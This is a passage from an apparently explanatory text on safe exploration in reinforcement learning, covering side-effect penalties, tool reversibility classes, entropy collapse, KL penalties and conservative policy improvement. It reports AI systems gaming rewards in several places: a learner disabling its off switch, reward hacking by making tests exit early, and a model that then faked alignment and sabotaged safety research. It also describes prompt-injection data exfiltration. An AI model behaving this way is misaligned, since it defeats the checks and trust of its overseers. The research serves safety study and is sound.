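Here N is the number of states, c is the current state and b is a baseline state for comparison. R(x; s) measures how easily the learner can get from x to s. In the simplest version, R is 1 if the learner can get there and 0 if it can't. Another version lowers R for each step the learner needs to get there.

A robot moves between two rooms, and a vase is either intact or broken, so there are four possible states. In the baseline state, the robot is in the left room and the vase is intact.

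| State | R before the vase breaks | R after it breaks | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left room, vase intact | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Right room, vase intact | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Left room, vase broken | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Right room, vase broken | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Breaking the vase puts two of the four states out of reach, so the penalty is 2/4 = 0.5. Walking into the other room has no penalty, because the robot can walk back.

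The learner maximises task reward − β × penalty. With β at 10, breaking the vase lowers the robot's score by 5 points. If walking around it lowers the score by only 2, the robot walks around it. A robot making an omelette worth 50 points still breaks the eggs, whereas a strict ban on irreversible actions would stop it from cooking. But the penalty again sets no hard limit, so the robot will break the vase if the reward for doing so is large enough.

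Earlier methods measured only whether the learner could get back to the baseline, so any irreversible action received the maximum penalty of 1, whether it broke one vase or a hundred. In a test where a robot had to push a box aside to reach its goal, this measure did not stop the robot from pushing the box permanently into a corner. Relative reachability did stop it, because a box in a corner rules out more states than a box in the open.

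The penalty doesn't increase in proportion to the damage, though. In a room with many vases, breaking the first puts half of all states out of reach, breaking the second puts half of the rest out of reach, and so on. The penalties are therefore 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125 for the first three vases, and about 0.001 for the tenth. A robot that has already broken nine has almost no reason to spare the next. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving some states more weight than others, which could help, but someone would have to supply the weights.

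### Compared with what?

The result depends heavily on the baseline. If the baseline is the starting state, the learner is also penalized for changes it didn't cause. Krakovna and colleagues simulated a small sushi restaurant in which a dish moves along a belt towards a hungry customer. Once the customer eats the dish, the starting state can't be restored, so the learner took the dish off the belt to avoid the penalty.

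Another baseline is the state the world would be in if the learner had done nothing since the start. With this baseline, the learner leaves the customer alone but can undo its own useful work. In one test, the learner earned a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it fell and broke. The vase would have broken if the learner had done nothing, so an intact vase counted as a departure from the baseline. After collecting its reward, the learner put the vase back on the belt.

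The baseline Krakovna and colleagues prefer is the state the world would be in if the learner had skipped only its latest action. Each change then counts once, and the learner gains nothing by reversing it later. To include delayed effects, such as a vase that breaks two steps after the learner puts it on a belt, the program has to simulate what follows from both the actual state and the baseline.

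The table shows where relative reachability led to the desired behaviour, in the version that lowers R with distance.

| Test | Starting state | No action since the start | Latest action skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi on a belt | No | Yes | Yes |
| Vase on a belt | Yes | No | Yes |
| Box near a corner | Yes | Yes | Yes |

These tests used tiny grids, and the program had a perfect model of what would happen if the learner did nothing. The researchers also chose the value of β that did best on a hidden score of what they really wanted, and a designer with a real robot wouldn't have that score. Computing reachability between every pair of states is impractical for anything much larger than these grids.

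Inaction isn't always a sensible baseline, either. If a driver does nothing on a winding road, the car crashes, so a learner judged against that baseline gets no penalty for spilling coffee in the car. In a test with an off switch, where the baseline was taking no action from the start, learners penalised only for losing options disabled the switch, while those penalised for any change in their options left it alone. But the second penalty also discourages useful changes.

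As on the cliff, the penalty does little to prevent harm during training, because the learners in these tests began with completely random moves and phased them out over 9,000 episodes.

### Reversibility classes for agents' tools

A language-model agent uses tools that edit files, query databases or send messages, and nobody can list every state these might lead to. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) instead have people classify each tool beforehand by how far its effects can be reversed. Before the agent uses a tool, a program looks up its class.

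| Class | What recovery takes | Suggested rule |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, as when the agent only reads | Act freely |
| R1, restorable | Writing back a saved earlier state | Act, then notify |
| R2, compensable | A further step with a known, limited cost | Ask, or use an approved budget |
| R3, hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time |
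| R4, irreversible | Nothing will do it | Never act without authorisation |

An action counts as restorable only if someone has saved the earlier state in full, the agent can restore that state without anyone's help, and nobody outside has seen the change or acted on it. An action's worst effect determines its class, and an unclassified tool counts as R4.

Restoring even a complete backup can erase work done since it was saved. In one experiment, an agent edited a file and a colleague later edited a different paragraph. Restoring the saved file erased the colleague's work in all four test files. A program that compared the three versions removed only the agent's edit, again in all four. When both edits were on the same line, the program left the file unchanged for a person to resolve. A test that checks only whether the earlier state was restored would therefore pass a restore that erased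 the colleague's work.

Reversibility can also depend on details that a tool's name doesn't reveal. In tests, reopening a closed browser tab recovered unsaved text from a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox, but not in Safari. All three browsers lost unsaved text from a rich-text editor. Waghmare and Sufi had also classed one command in Git, a program that tracks versions of code, as restorable, but they found that its documented undo lost the record of an unfinished merge.

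The reversibility classes depend on the judgment of whoever assigns them. Waghmare and Sufi's register of 536 tools was drafted with help from AI. Sufi reviewed a sample of 148 tools, mostly by approving ratings that an AI proposed. The new ratings matched the register for 75 tools, were less reversible for 67 and were more reversible for 6. The sample overrepresented tools from the middle classes, so the mismatch may be smaller across the whole register. The result still suggests that people using the same five definitions can disagree about which tools each one covers.

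*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter filter that blocks any change it can't find a reliable way to reverse, but average task scores rose in only 8 of 18 combinations of model and task area.

### What no undo reaches

If an agent emails a customer's medical history to the wrong person, it may be able to delete the message from the server, but the recipient may already have read it. Waghmare and Sufi therefore put any deliberate delivery of content to outsiders in R4, even if the agent can delete the stored message or a backup exists.

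Relative reachability has this difficulty too. Unless the model's states include what the recipient knows, sending the message makes no state unreachable, so the penalty is zero. A reset policy that restores every file to its original condition would likewise count as successful.

Disclosure can also result from steps that each look harmless. An agent may read a private file and then request a web page, and the request can carry some of the file's contents. Once an agent has read data, Waghmare and Sufi's program classifies any tool that could send data out as R4, unless every destination is on an approved list.

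They tested this rule on recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older model. In 29 runs, they could link a successful attack on the agent to a particular action. The rule would have paused that action in all 29, while a simpler rule that requires approval for every change to stored data would have paused it in 18. The other 11 were caught only because the first rule treats web requests as a possible way for data to leave. In 1,209 ordinary runs, the first rule would have required approval 1,904 times, compared with 1,895 for the simpler one. The replay counted only pauses, so it doesn't show how often a person would have refused the harmful action, or approved it out of habit after so many harmless ones.

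## Exploration when language models are trained by reinforcement

A language model that practises on maths problems explores by writing different answers to the same question, so it doesn't need a practice environment such as a copy of a web shop. It writes one token at a time. The model gives every possible next token a probability, and the program draws one at random using those probabilities, so eight attempts at a problem usually produce eight different texts.

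A checking program then scores each answer, typically 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. GRPO, a widely used algorithm for it, compares each score with the others in its group:

advantage = (score − group average) / group standard deviation.

If two of the eight answers are correct, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct answer then has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training makes the tokens in the correct answers more likely and those in the wrong answers less likely.

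If all eight answers in a group are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. When each answer has a 1% chance of being correct, a group of eight contains a correct one only about 8% of the time. Progress on hard problems therefore depends on how varied the answers are.

A language model that gives a wrong answer to a maths problem harms nobody, unlike a drone that crashes while trying a new manoeuvre. The danger is mostly in what the model learns when a bad answer scores well.

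### How the variety shrinks

Researchers measure variety by entropy, −Σ p log p, where p runs over the probabilities of the possible next tokens. Four equally likely tokens have an entropy of 1.39. If one has a probability of 97% and the others 1% each, the entropy is 0.17. In many training runs, entropy drops sharply early on, which researchers call entropy collapse.

Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning*, show why entropy falls during training. Rewarding a token that is already likely concentrates the probabilities further, while rewarding a rare one spreads them out. A well-prepared model's likely tokens are mostly good, so training mostly rewards them and entropy falls. In their experiments, GRPO reduced entropy by nearly 90%.

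Sampling adds to the problem. Suppose a model solves a problem by method A in 45% of its attempts, by method B in 5%, and fails in the rest. If attempts are sampled in groups of eight, about two-thirds of the groups won't include method B at all. Training on those groups shifts probability to method A, partly from method B, which makes B even rarer.

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, fitted a simple formula to runs in which nobody controlled entropy:

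performance = c − a × e^H,

where H is entropy and a and c are constants for the run. With a = 20 and c = 60, performance is about 6 at an entropy of 1, 27 at 0.5 and 38 at 0.1. It can never exceed 40, the value at zero entropy. By the time entropy reaches 0.1, the model has made nearly all the progress it can make, however long training continues.

That ceiling applies only if entropy is allowed to fall. In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025), the researchers kept a model's entropy near its starting level, which preserved the variety of its outputs. Its accuracy on a set of competition problems still rose, and exceeded that of a model trained without such control.

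Rounding in training software may have caused some of the reported entropy collapses. Algorithms like GRPO stop pushing a token's probability once it has changed by a set proportion, often 20% in either direction. Petrenko and colleagues found that common training software rounds numbers in a way that makes this change look too large on average, so good but rare tokens hit the upper limit too early. When they fixed the rounding and used a more precise number format, one algorithm's entropy went from collapsing to rising rapidly.

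Entropy collapse also makes a model harder to train again. Petrenko and colleagues trained models on competition maths and then on tasks in simulated phone and computer apps, or in the reverse order. Models whose entropy had collapsed in the first stage did markedly worse in the second.

### Ways to keep exploring

Adding an entropy bonus to the reward can encourage nonsense as well as exploration. *PAEC* (2026) points out that a uniform bonus can shift probability to very unlikely tokens. Even a small shift does a lot of damage in a long text. If 1% of the probability at every position goes to nonsensical tokens, only about one in 23,000 answers of 1,000 tokens will contain none. *PAEC* therefore encourages entropy only at positions where the choice of token matters to the reasoning.

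Cui and colleagues instead restrained updates to tokens with both a high probability and a high advantage, because these updates reduce entropy most. Clip-Cov leaves some of these tokens out of the update, and KL-Cov penalises changes to them. The table gives average scores over seven maths benchmarks, taken from *Recipe* (2025), a guide to the method in the documentation of the training library verl. "Clip-higher", an earlier remedy, raises the limit on how much a token's probability can grow.

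| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 38.6 | 45.8 |
| Clip-higher | 38.8 | 47.2 |
| Clip-Cov | 40.4 | 50.3 |
| KL-Cov | 40.6 | 52.2 |

The larger model gained much more, particularly on hard problems. KL-Cov raised the model's score on the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, from 16.2 to 30.8.

A fixed amount of pressure toward exploration can be too weak at one stage of training and too strong at another. Petrenko and colleagues' REPO lowers the advantage of likely tokens and raises that of unlikely ones, doubling this correction when entropy is below its starting level and halving it when entropy is above. A second method, ADAPO, raises or lowers the upper limit on probability growth to control entropy. Both scored higher than the algorithms they modify.

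Curiosity rewards, which drew game-playing learners to new places, can also reward new lines of reasoning. Dai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *CDE*, first tried counting visits. They converted each answer into a short code and counted how often each code came up, but most answers got the same code or a neighbouring one, so the counts said little about novelty. They then used how unlikely an answer is under the model that wrote it. If B is the average of −log(probability) over the answer's tokens, the reward becomes

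score + w × min(|score|/κ, α × B).

The weights w and α set the size of the bonus, and κ caps it at a fraction of the score's magnitude. If a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one −1, with w = 1 and κ = 3, a correct but very surprising answer can receive up to 1.33, while a wrong one can receive at most −0.67. Confident mistakes get the smallest bonus and so the worst reward. Dai and colleagues used a different bonus for algorithms that also train a network to predict rewards, the disagreement among several such predictions.

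In tests with a 4-billion-parameter model, the surprise bonus raised GRPO's average over four maths benchmarks from 48.2 to 50.6. On the 2024 AIME, the share of problems solved at least once in 16 attempts rose from 41.9% to 48.5%. The gain depended on removing the bonus later in training, since the average stayed at 48.2 with a constant bonus.

The cap ties the curiosity bonus to the score, so it protects against surprising wrong answers, but not against wrong answers that the checker marks correct. If such an answer is also unusual, it earns the largest bonus.

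### New abilities, or old ones made reliable

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning does more than make a language model more likely to give answers it could already produce. If it doesn't, exploration has a narrower role than it has for a robot discovering how to walk.

The main evidence comes from comparing a model's *pass@k*, the share of problems it solves at least once in k attempts, before and after training. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them with many. On one set of problems, an original model with 32 billion parameters led by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this. When the researchers read the original model's reasoning on 25 very hard problems it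 had solved from another set, they found at least one sound solution for 24 of them. They concluded that training makes a model better at producing solutions it could already reach, and may leave it unable to reach some others.

*RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) supports that conclusion, reporting that training changed the probabilities of a model's outputs without reshaping how the model internally represents arithmetic errors.

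Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, rechecked the pass@k evidence and found much of it weaker than it looked. Only one of nine published models passed a strict statistical test for leading at few attempts and trailing at many, and it failed after a correction for testing several models. Limits on answer length also distorted the comparison. At a limit of 8,000 tokens, one original model left 30.6% of its answers unfinished, compared with 12.2% for its trained version, and the checker counted every unfinished answer as wrong.

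The effect partly persisted on 1,060 fresh competition problems with four times as much space. Two small models fell behind their original when given many attempts, but two larger ones showed no clear loss. Yang also trained four versions of one small model with GRPO. All four fell behind that model at around 200 attempts and were still behind at 4,096.

Yang's results show that training can have opposite effects on equally hard problems. The original model solved each of two AIME problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After training, the model solved one of them in 105 attempts and the other in none. Most hard problems became easier. The losses came from 2% to 3% of the problems the original could solve, on which the trained model kept giving the same wrong answer. Even when Yang supplied the first part of a correct solution, up to 4,096 tokens, the model usually failed to finish it.

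Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* that a falling pass@k can hide real gains. A model that solves a problem once in eight attempts is practically certain to solve it at least once in 256, so more training on that problem can't raise pass@256, but it can narrow the model's answers to other problems. In one run, the last 15 of 20 epochs raised pass@1 only from 37.3% to 37.7% and cut pass@256 from 75.2% to 70.6%. Training only on problems with no success in eight attempts raised pass@256 above the original model's on difficult benchmarks.

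They also found that some problems the original model never solved in 256 attempts became solvable during ordinary training. This is weaker evidence of a new ability than it sounds, because no finite number of failures can show that the ability was absent before. A model with a 0.1% chance of solving a problem fails 256 times in a row about 77% of the time, so the original model could probably have solved some of these problems with more attempts.

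On balance, the evidence favours sharpening as the main effect, at least in the open models of up to 32 billion parameters that these studies used. This is only mildly reassuring for safety, because training can still turn a rare harmful answer into a common one. If the model gives such an answer once in a thousand attempts, a test of 100 answers before training has about a 90% chance of missing it.

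### The penalty for straying from the reference model

Developers often limit such changes by penalising the model for moving away from a reference model, the version it started from. The learner maximises

average reward − b × KL(π, π₀).

Here π(x) is the probability of answer x under the model in training, and π₀(x) is its probability under the reference model. KL is the average of log(π(x)/π₀(x)) over answers sampled from the model in training. The designer chooses the weight b.

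One policy maximises this exactly:

π*(x) = π₀(x) × exp(r(x)/b) / Z,

where r(x) is the reward for x, and Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, derive it by rewriting the objective. It equals b × log Z − b × KL(π, π*). The first term doesn't depend on π, and KL is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are the same, so π* is the best choice. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) describes this as updating a belief, with the reference model as the starting belief and the reward as the evidence.

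An exploit is an answer that gets a high score without doing the task. Suppose the reference model gives an exploit with probability 0.001, and the exploit earns a reward of 1 while all honest answers earn 0. With b = 0.1, the exploit's weight before dividing by Z is 0.001 × exp(1/0.1), or about 22.0, and the honest answers' weight stays at 0.999. The exploit's new probability is therefore 22.0/(22.0 + 0.999), or about 96%. With b = 1, its weight is 0.001 × exp(1), or about 0.0027, and its new probability is about 0.3%.

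The change between these two outcomes is abrupt. The probability rises from about 13% at b = 0.2 to 44% at b = 0.15. Making the exploit certain adds about 1 to the reward but incurs a penalty of b × log 1,000, or about 6.9b. This penalty is about 0.69 at b = 0.1, less than the added reward, but about 6.9 at b = 1, far more than the added reward.

The formula limits how much an answer's probability can grow. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the probability can grow by at most a factor of exp(1/b), and an answer that the reference model never gives stays impossible. With b = 0.1, an answer that starts at one in a billion can rise to at most about one in 45,000, which is still about 22 times in a million answers.

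The bound depends on the scale of the reward. Multiplying all the rewards by ten gives b = 1 the effect that b = 0.1 had before. The bound also applies just to the best policy under the formula, and training only approximates that policy.

More fundamentally, the penalty can't distinguish good departures from bad ones. An excellent proof with a reference probability of 0.001 and a reward of 1 is treated exactly like the exploit. At b = 1, the penalty keeps both rare. This is one reason why, as Petrenko and colleagues note, several recent methods for training reasoning have dropped the penalty or applied it only to some tokens. Developers who make either change also lose the bound.

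### When the reference model is only an imitation

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) also object, in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, that staying close to the reference model isn't the same as staying close to people, because the model usually learned by predicting human text. Suppose a careful person would never take a certain action. A model trained on only a sample of that person's behaviour can't rule the action out, so it assigns it a small probability. A policy that matches the model's probabilities then has zero KL divergence from the model but infinite KL divergence from the person.

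Their theorem shows how a learner could exploit this. It concerns an ideal predictor that considers every computable explanation of its data and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. For each explanation of how people behave, another makes identical predictions until some event that has never happened, then predicts reward-seeking behaviour. If the second explanation's program is 20 bits longer, its initial weight is about a millionth of the first's. As with Cohen and Hutter's doom model, no data from before the event can reduce that ratio.

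Once the event happens, a learner can follow the reward-seeking twin indefinitely with a total KL divergence of about 20 bits. More training data doesn't change this much. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that has never happened grows extraordinarily slowly with the amount of data.

The researchers tested part of the argument with Mixtral, an openly available language model from 2023. A copy trained by reinforcement played a teacher, and the original model played a student. The teacher's reward depended on how positive another program rated the student's replies. An ordinary KL penalty was hard to tune. A low penalty had no effect once the teacher had found a good enough strategy, and a high one kept the teacher from learning at all. The researchers therefore gave the teacher a fixed KL budget of 10 or 20 units for each conversation.

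The teacher learned to say nothing because an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward, and the teacher's silence allowed many such replies. It used most of its budget at the start to establish the silence, since once a conversation has gone quiet, more silence is likely.

A KL divergence budget of 10 units allows behaviour with a probability of one in 22,000 under the reference policy to become certain. With 20 units, the initial probability can be as low as one in 485 million. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real conversation in 22,000 has a teacher who keeps answering a student with silence. When another language model compared transcripts, it rated the original teacher above the one with a budget of 20 in 89% of cases. Longer conversations didn't weaken the effect, so an average KL divergence per token can make a policy look closer to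 the reference than it is.

How worrying this is depends on the task. When a sound checker scores maths answers, near-maximal reward means correct answers. Cohen and colleagues are concerned with capable agents that could get the most reward by taking control of it. Their theorem describes a predictor that nobody can compute, and the experiment doesn't test whether reward-seeking behaviour is as simple as the theorem requires. It does show that a model trained under a tight KL budget can still behave quite unlike its reference. The researchers also argue that limiting total variation distance, another measure of the gap between policies, would work worse than limiting KL, even if the reference were a perfect copy of the trusted person.

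The proposed solution is a more pessimistic reference model, which gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible explanation gives it. If three explanations give an action probabilities of 20%, 10% and zero, the model gives it zero. The probabilities then add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the model asks a person for help. If the true explanation is among the plausible ones, staying close to this model guarantees staying at least as close to the trusted person. But nobody knows how to build a practical version, and a learner held this close to human behaviour may never do much better than people.

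### Limits on harmful answers

A penalty for straying from the starting model doesn't measure harm, so some developers score harm separately. Safe RLHF (2023) trains separate models on human judgements of helpfulness and harm. It then maximises helpfulness while keeping *average* harm below a limit, using the same kind of adjustable penalty as the Lagrangian methods.

Safe RLHF limits the average harm score across answers. Harmful answers score above zero and safe ones below, so safe answers can offset harmful ones. For example, if 90 of 100 answers score −1 and the other 10 are seriously harmful and score +8, the average is (−90 + 80)/100 = −0.1, which is within a limit of zero. A model over the limit can also get back under it by making its safe answers blander and less useful, while still giving the same harmful answers to dangerous questions.

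Rectified Policy Optimization, published in 2025, addresses this offsetting by replacing the limit on the average with a limit for every question. It counts only harm above the limit, so a safe answer counts as zero, and making it blander no longer lowers the average. In the example, the average becomes 80/100 = 0.8, and it reaches zero only when no answer is over the limit. Wei (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Trustworthy AI*, lists the method among the efforts to connect the theory of safe reinforcement learning with practice.

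The stricter limit still relies on the model that scores harm. If that model scores a dangerous answer at −1, the rectified count is zero, and training may make that answer more likely because it scores well for helpfulness.

### Scoring without doing the task

Even an undramatic exploit can ruin a training run. Verma describes a run in which the reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. Verma's remedy for exploits of a reward with several parts is to make the reward depend on correctness. For example, an answer might get half a point for being correct and half for using a search tool properly. A model can then get the second half on every question by searching and answering carelessly. If the search counts only when the answer is correct, this strategy no longer works. The remedy is only as good as the test of correctness, which the model may also be able to exploit.

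*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (Anthropic, 2025) studied what else a model learns when it finds such exploits. The researchers first taught a model about ways to cheat on programming tasks, such as making a test program exit early so that it reported success. They then trained the model by reinforcement on real programming environments where these tricks worked, and it learned to use them. In terms of the formula above, teaching the model about the tricks raised their reference probability, which made them much easier to find by sampling.

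Besides using programming tricks, the trained model was more likely to cooperate with malicious users, pretended to share its developers' aims, and sometimes tried to sabotage safety research when working as a coding agent. Ordinary safety training on chat conversations made it behave well in chats, but some of the bad behaviour remained when it worked as an agent.

Three changes helped. Preventing the exploits removed the cause, and safety training on more varied tasks reduced the wider effects. The third was telling the model during training that using the exploits was acceptable. The model still learned to cheat on the programming tasks, but the cheating no longer led to sabotage and deception elsewhere. Because this instruction does not stop the model from finding exploits during exploration, developers still have to repair the tests that reward them.

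## Improving a live system without falling below its present performance

An online shop that wants a better landing page already has customers, so each experiment may reduce its sales, whereas a language model in training can write thousands of wrong answers before anyone uses it. But unlike the cliff walker, the shop has a baseline policy, the one now in use, and knows how well that policy performs. It can set a floor based on that performance and keep learning as long as its total earnings stay above the floor.

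### A floor under total reward

Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, treat this as a bandit problem. A learner repeatedly chooses between options whose average rewards it doesn't know, and its choices don't affect what the options pay later. One option is the baseline. The learner must meet this condition on every day t, not just at the end:

total reward over t days ≥ (1 − a) × t × the baseline's average daily reward.

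The shop chooses a, the share of the baseline page's earnings it is willing to risk. Suppose a is 5%, the baseline page earns 10 a day and a new page might earn nothing. The floor rises by 9.5 a day, so each day with the baseline page adds 0.5 to a reserve above the floor, and a day with a worthless new page uses up 9.5. The shop must therefore use the baseline page for 19 days before it first tries the new one. If the new page earns nothing on day 20, the shop still has 190, which meets the floor of 9.5 × 20 = 190. If it tried the new page a day earlier and earned nothing, it would have 180, below that day's floor of 180.5.

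Wu and colleagues' algorithm, Conservative UCB, keeps an upper and a lower confidence bound on each option's average reward. Each day it picks out the option with the highest upper bound, but uses it only if the floor would hold even if this option, and every other new option used so far, were worth only its lower bound. Otherwise it uses the baseline that day. One noisy day hardly raises a new page's lower bound, so at first the shop can try the page only about once every 20 days. As evidence builds up, trials use less of the reserve. Once the page's lower bound is 8, another trial uses 1.5, which three days with the old page restore. Once the lower bound reaches 9.5, the shop can use the new page every day.

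A stricter floor slows learning. The wait before the first trial is (1 − a)/a days, which is 9 days if a is 10% and 99 days if a is 1%. The floor also increases total regret by an amount roughly proportional to 1/a and to the number of new options. This extra regret grows very slowly with time, while ordinary regret can grow with the square root of the number of days, so the floor matters less the longer the shop continues. Wu and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do much better in the worst case. A simpler plan is to build up one large reserve and then explore without restriction, but this multiplies the worst-case regret by a factor proportional to 1/a instead of adding to it.

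The floor offers limited protection because it applies to the running total. After 1,900 days with the old page, the reserve is 950, enough for 100 days in a row with no income. A shop that has to pay wages every month could restart the count each month, but it could then try an unknown page only once a month. The guarantee also covers only average rewards, so bad luck can still take actual earnings below the floor.

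A shop with many visitors can test a new page without waiting by showing it to only 5% of them. If the page earns nothing, the shop still makes about 95% of its usual daily earnings. This protects the shop's income but not those visitors, who may get a page that doesn't work.

The best action may also depend on the customer. *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (2016) handles this by assuming that each action's expected reward is a weighted sum of known features. All actions share the same unknown weights, so trying one also provides evidence about the others.

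Keeping performance above a minimum is harder when actions have lasting effects. Suppose a shop tries a new rule for ordering stock and empties its warehouse. When it goes back to the old rule, it earns less than usual until new stock arrives. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points out that returning to the baseline may therefore not immediately rebuild the reserve of past earnings above the minimum, so the learner has to be more cautious about leaving the baseline.

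### Testing a new policy on old records

The shop could also require evidence that a new policy is good enough before using it. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, get this evidence from records of earlier policies. The user sets a minimum performance and a probability δ, and the algorithm returns a policy below that minimum with probability at most δ.

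The algorithm estimates how a new policy would have performed by reweighting the records. Suppose the old policy offered a discount on 20% of visits and the new one would offer it on 40%. A recorded visit with a discount then counts 0.4/0.2 = 2 times, and one without counts 0.6/0.8 = 0.75 times. In a sequence of decisions the weights multiply, so a record with ten discounts in a row counts 1,024 times. A few such records can dominate the estimate and make it very noisy. If the old policy never offered discounts, the records contain no information about what discounts earn, and the method underestimates a policy that relies on them.

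The algorithm uses a fifth of the records to search for one promising policy and the rest to test it. If the lower confidence bound on the policy's performance is at least the minimum, the algorithm returns the policy. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found" and the shop keeps its old policy. The algorithm tests the policy on separate records because a search tends to pick policies that look good by luck, as it does in a flawed simulator.

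The test can reject a good policy because there are too few records. Suppose the minimum acceptable performance is 0.50, the new policy's estimated performance is 0.55 and the standard deviation of the reweighted results is 0.4. A standard 95% lower bound reaches 0.50 after about 175 recorded sequences. If the estimate is only 0.51, it takes about 4,300. If reweighting makes the standard deviation ten times larger, both figures rise a hundredfold.

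Thomas and colleagues offer three ways to calculate the bound. The one with no extra assumptions was so conservative that it made no errors in 100,000 simulated trials, although the allowed error rate was 5%. The other two need fewer records, but their true error rate may exceed δ.

The risk of a bad update also adds up over repeated updates. *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) limits the chance of any bad update in k rounds to k × δ, where δ is the limit for a single round. With δ at 5%, the limit reaches 100% after 20 updates and no longer guarantees anything. A shop that updates daily and wants to keep its total risk over a year to 5% has to set δ at about 0.014%, which requires more data for each test.

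*Conformal Policy Control* (2026) guarantees a limit on *average* loss instead of a high probability of meeting the minimum. It also filters a new policy's proposed actions, so it can use some policies that would be unsafe without the filter.

### Copying the baseline where records are scarce

*Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017) presents SPIBB, a method that counts how often each action occurs in each state in the recorded data. Where the count is below a threshold, the new policy copies the baseline policy's probability for that action. It gives the remaining probability in that state to the action with the highest estimated value among those whose counts meet the threshold.

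Suppose a helpline program responds to billing complaints with a refund in 60% of cases, a transfer to a person in 38% and a form in 2%. Its 200 recorded calls include 120 refunds, 76 transfers and 4 forms. The estimated values of these responses are 5, 7 and 20, but the 20 comes from four lucky calls. A learner that relied only on the estimates would send everyone a form. With a threshold of 10 calls, SPIBB keeps the form at 2% because it has too few calls, and uses transfers for the other 98% because their estimated value is higher than that of refunds.

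SPIBB changes nothing in a state where fewer than two actions have enough records, but can still improve the policy in other states. The test by Thomas and colleagues accepts or rejects a whole policy, so one poorly supported change can block several good ones. SPIBB requires access to the baseline policy, whereas the test requires a specified minimum performance level and records of how likely each action was.

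Laroche and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the new policy is worse than the baseline by at most

4V/(1 − γ) × √((2/N) × ln(2 × S × A × 2^S/δ)) − G.

Here N is the threshold, S and A are the numbers of states and actions, V is the highest possible total reward, and G is the improvement predicted from the records. For a grid with 25 squares, four moves, V = 1, γ = 0.95 and δ = 5%, N has to reach about 33 million before the first term falls to 0.1. The follow-up paper *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019) used N = 10 in its experiments, which is far too low for the formula to guarantee anything.

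The case for using SPIBB in practice therefore rests on experiments. On randomly generated problems, Laroche and colleagues found it both safer and better on average than earlier methods. Two of those methods include a safety test, but their new policies failed it every time, so enforcing it would have meant always keeping the baseline.

A variant of SPIBB can lower the probability of an action with few records but can't raise it. If the helpline's four forms had gone badly, the variant would stop sending forms. It has no safety proof, but it did even better than the original in most of the experiments. Laroche and colleagues note that this advantage may not hold when a system learns in repeated rounds, because it may then be better to keep exploring those actions, and a helpline that stops sending forms will never get a fifth record.

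### Cooling buildings

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) reports the best-documented field trial of this kind. DeepMind, Google and the building-systems company Trane tested a learned controller against Trane's rule-based one at two sites. One was a plant that cooled several university buildings, and the other served a building with shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic.

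The researchers first trained the learned controller on records of the existing controller. Every five minutes, it evaluated 100,000 combinations of settings that respected fixed equipment limits. Several neural networks predicted each combination's energy use and 24 measurements that had to stay within limits, such as temperatures. The controller discarded any combination predicted to break a limit, after allowing a margin for differences between the networks' predictions. It usually chose the remaining combination with the lowest energy use on a pessimistic estimate, but occasionally explored by favouring combinations that might save a lot of energy. The building's own system could still alter settings that failed its safety checks. The researchers retrained the networks every day on all the data so far.

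The researchers switched between the two controllers daily so that both ran in similar weather. The learned controller used about 9% less energy at the university and 13% less at the mixed-use building.

The method behind these savings does not guarantee performance at least as good as the baseline's. The algorithm never compares its energy use with the baseline's, and its limits hold only if its predictions are right. Luo and colleagues made manual adjustments when necessary. They tolerated small violations of the limits but found it very hard to obtain specific penalties for them. Switching controllers daily limited the risk, because a learned controller that used 10% more energy would have raised the total by only about 5%.

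The evidence from data centres is patchier. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) describes a 2016 report that neural-network recommendations had cut Google's cooling energy by 40%, but critics faulted the report for its lack of peer review and reproducibility. It also cites a 2025 paper by Zhan and colleagues that reported savings of 14% to 21% in a working data centre from a policy trained on existing records.

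*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) doesn't count Google's data centres as a confirmed use of reinforcement learning without a public primary source, although Luo and colleagues, many of them Google or DeepMind staff, describe their algorithm as similar to the one used there. The survey counts their building trials as two live experiments rather than a lasting rollout. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) likewise concludes that evidence from deployment lags behind the algorithms. Learned cooling can save energy under operating limits, but few public results show how it performs over several years.

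### Showing people unfamiliar items

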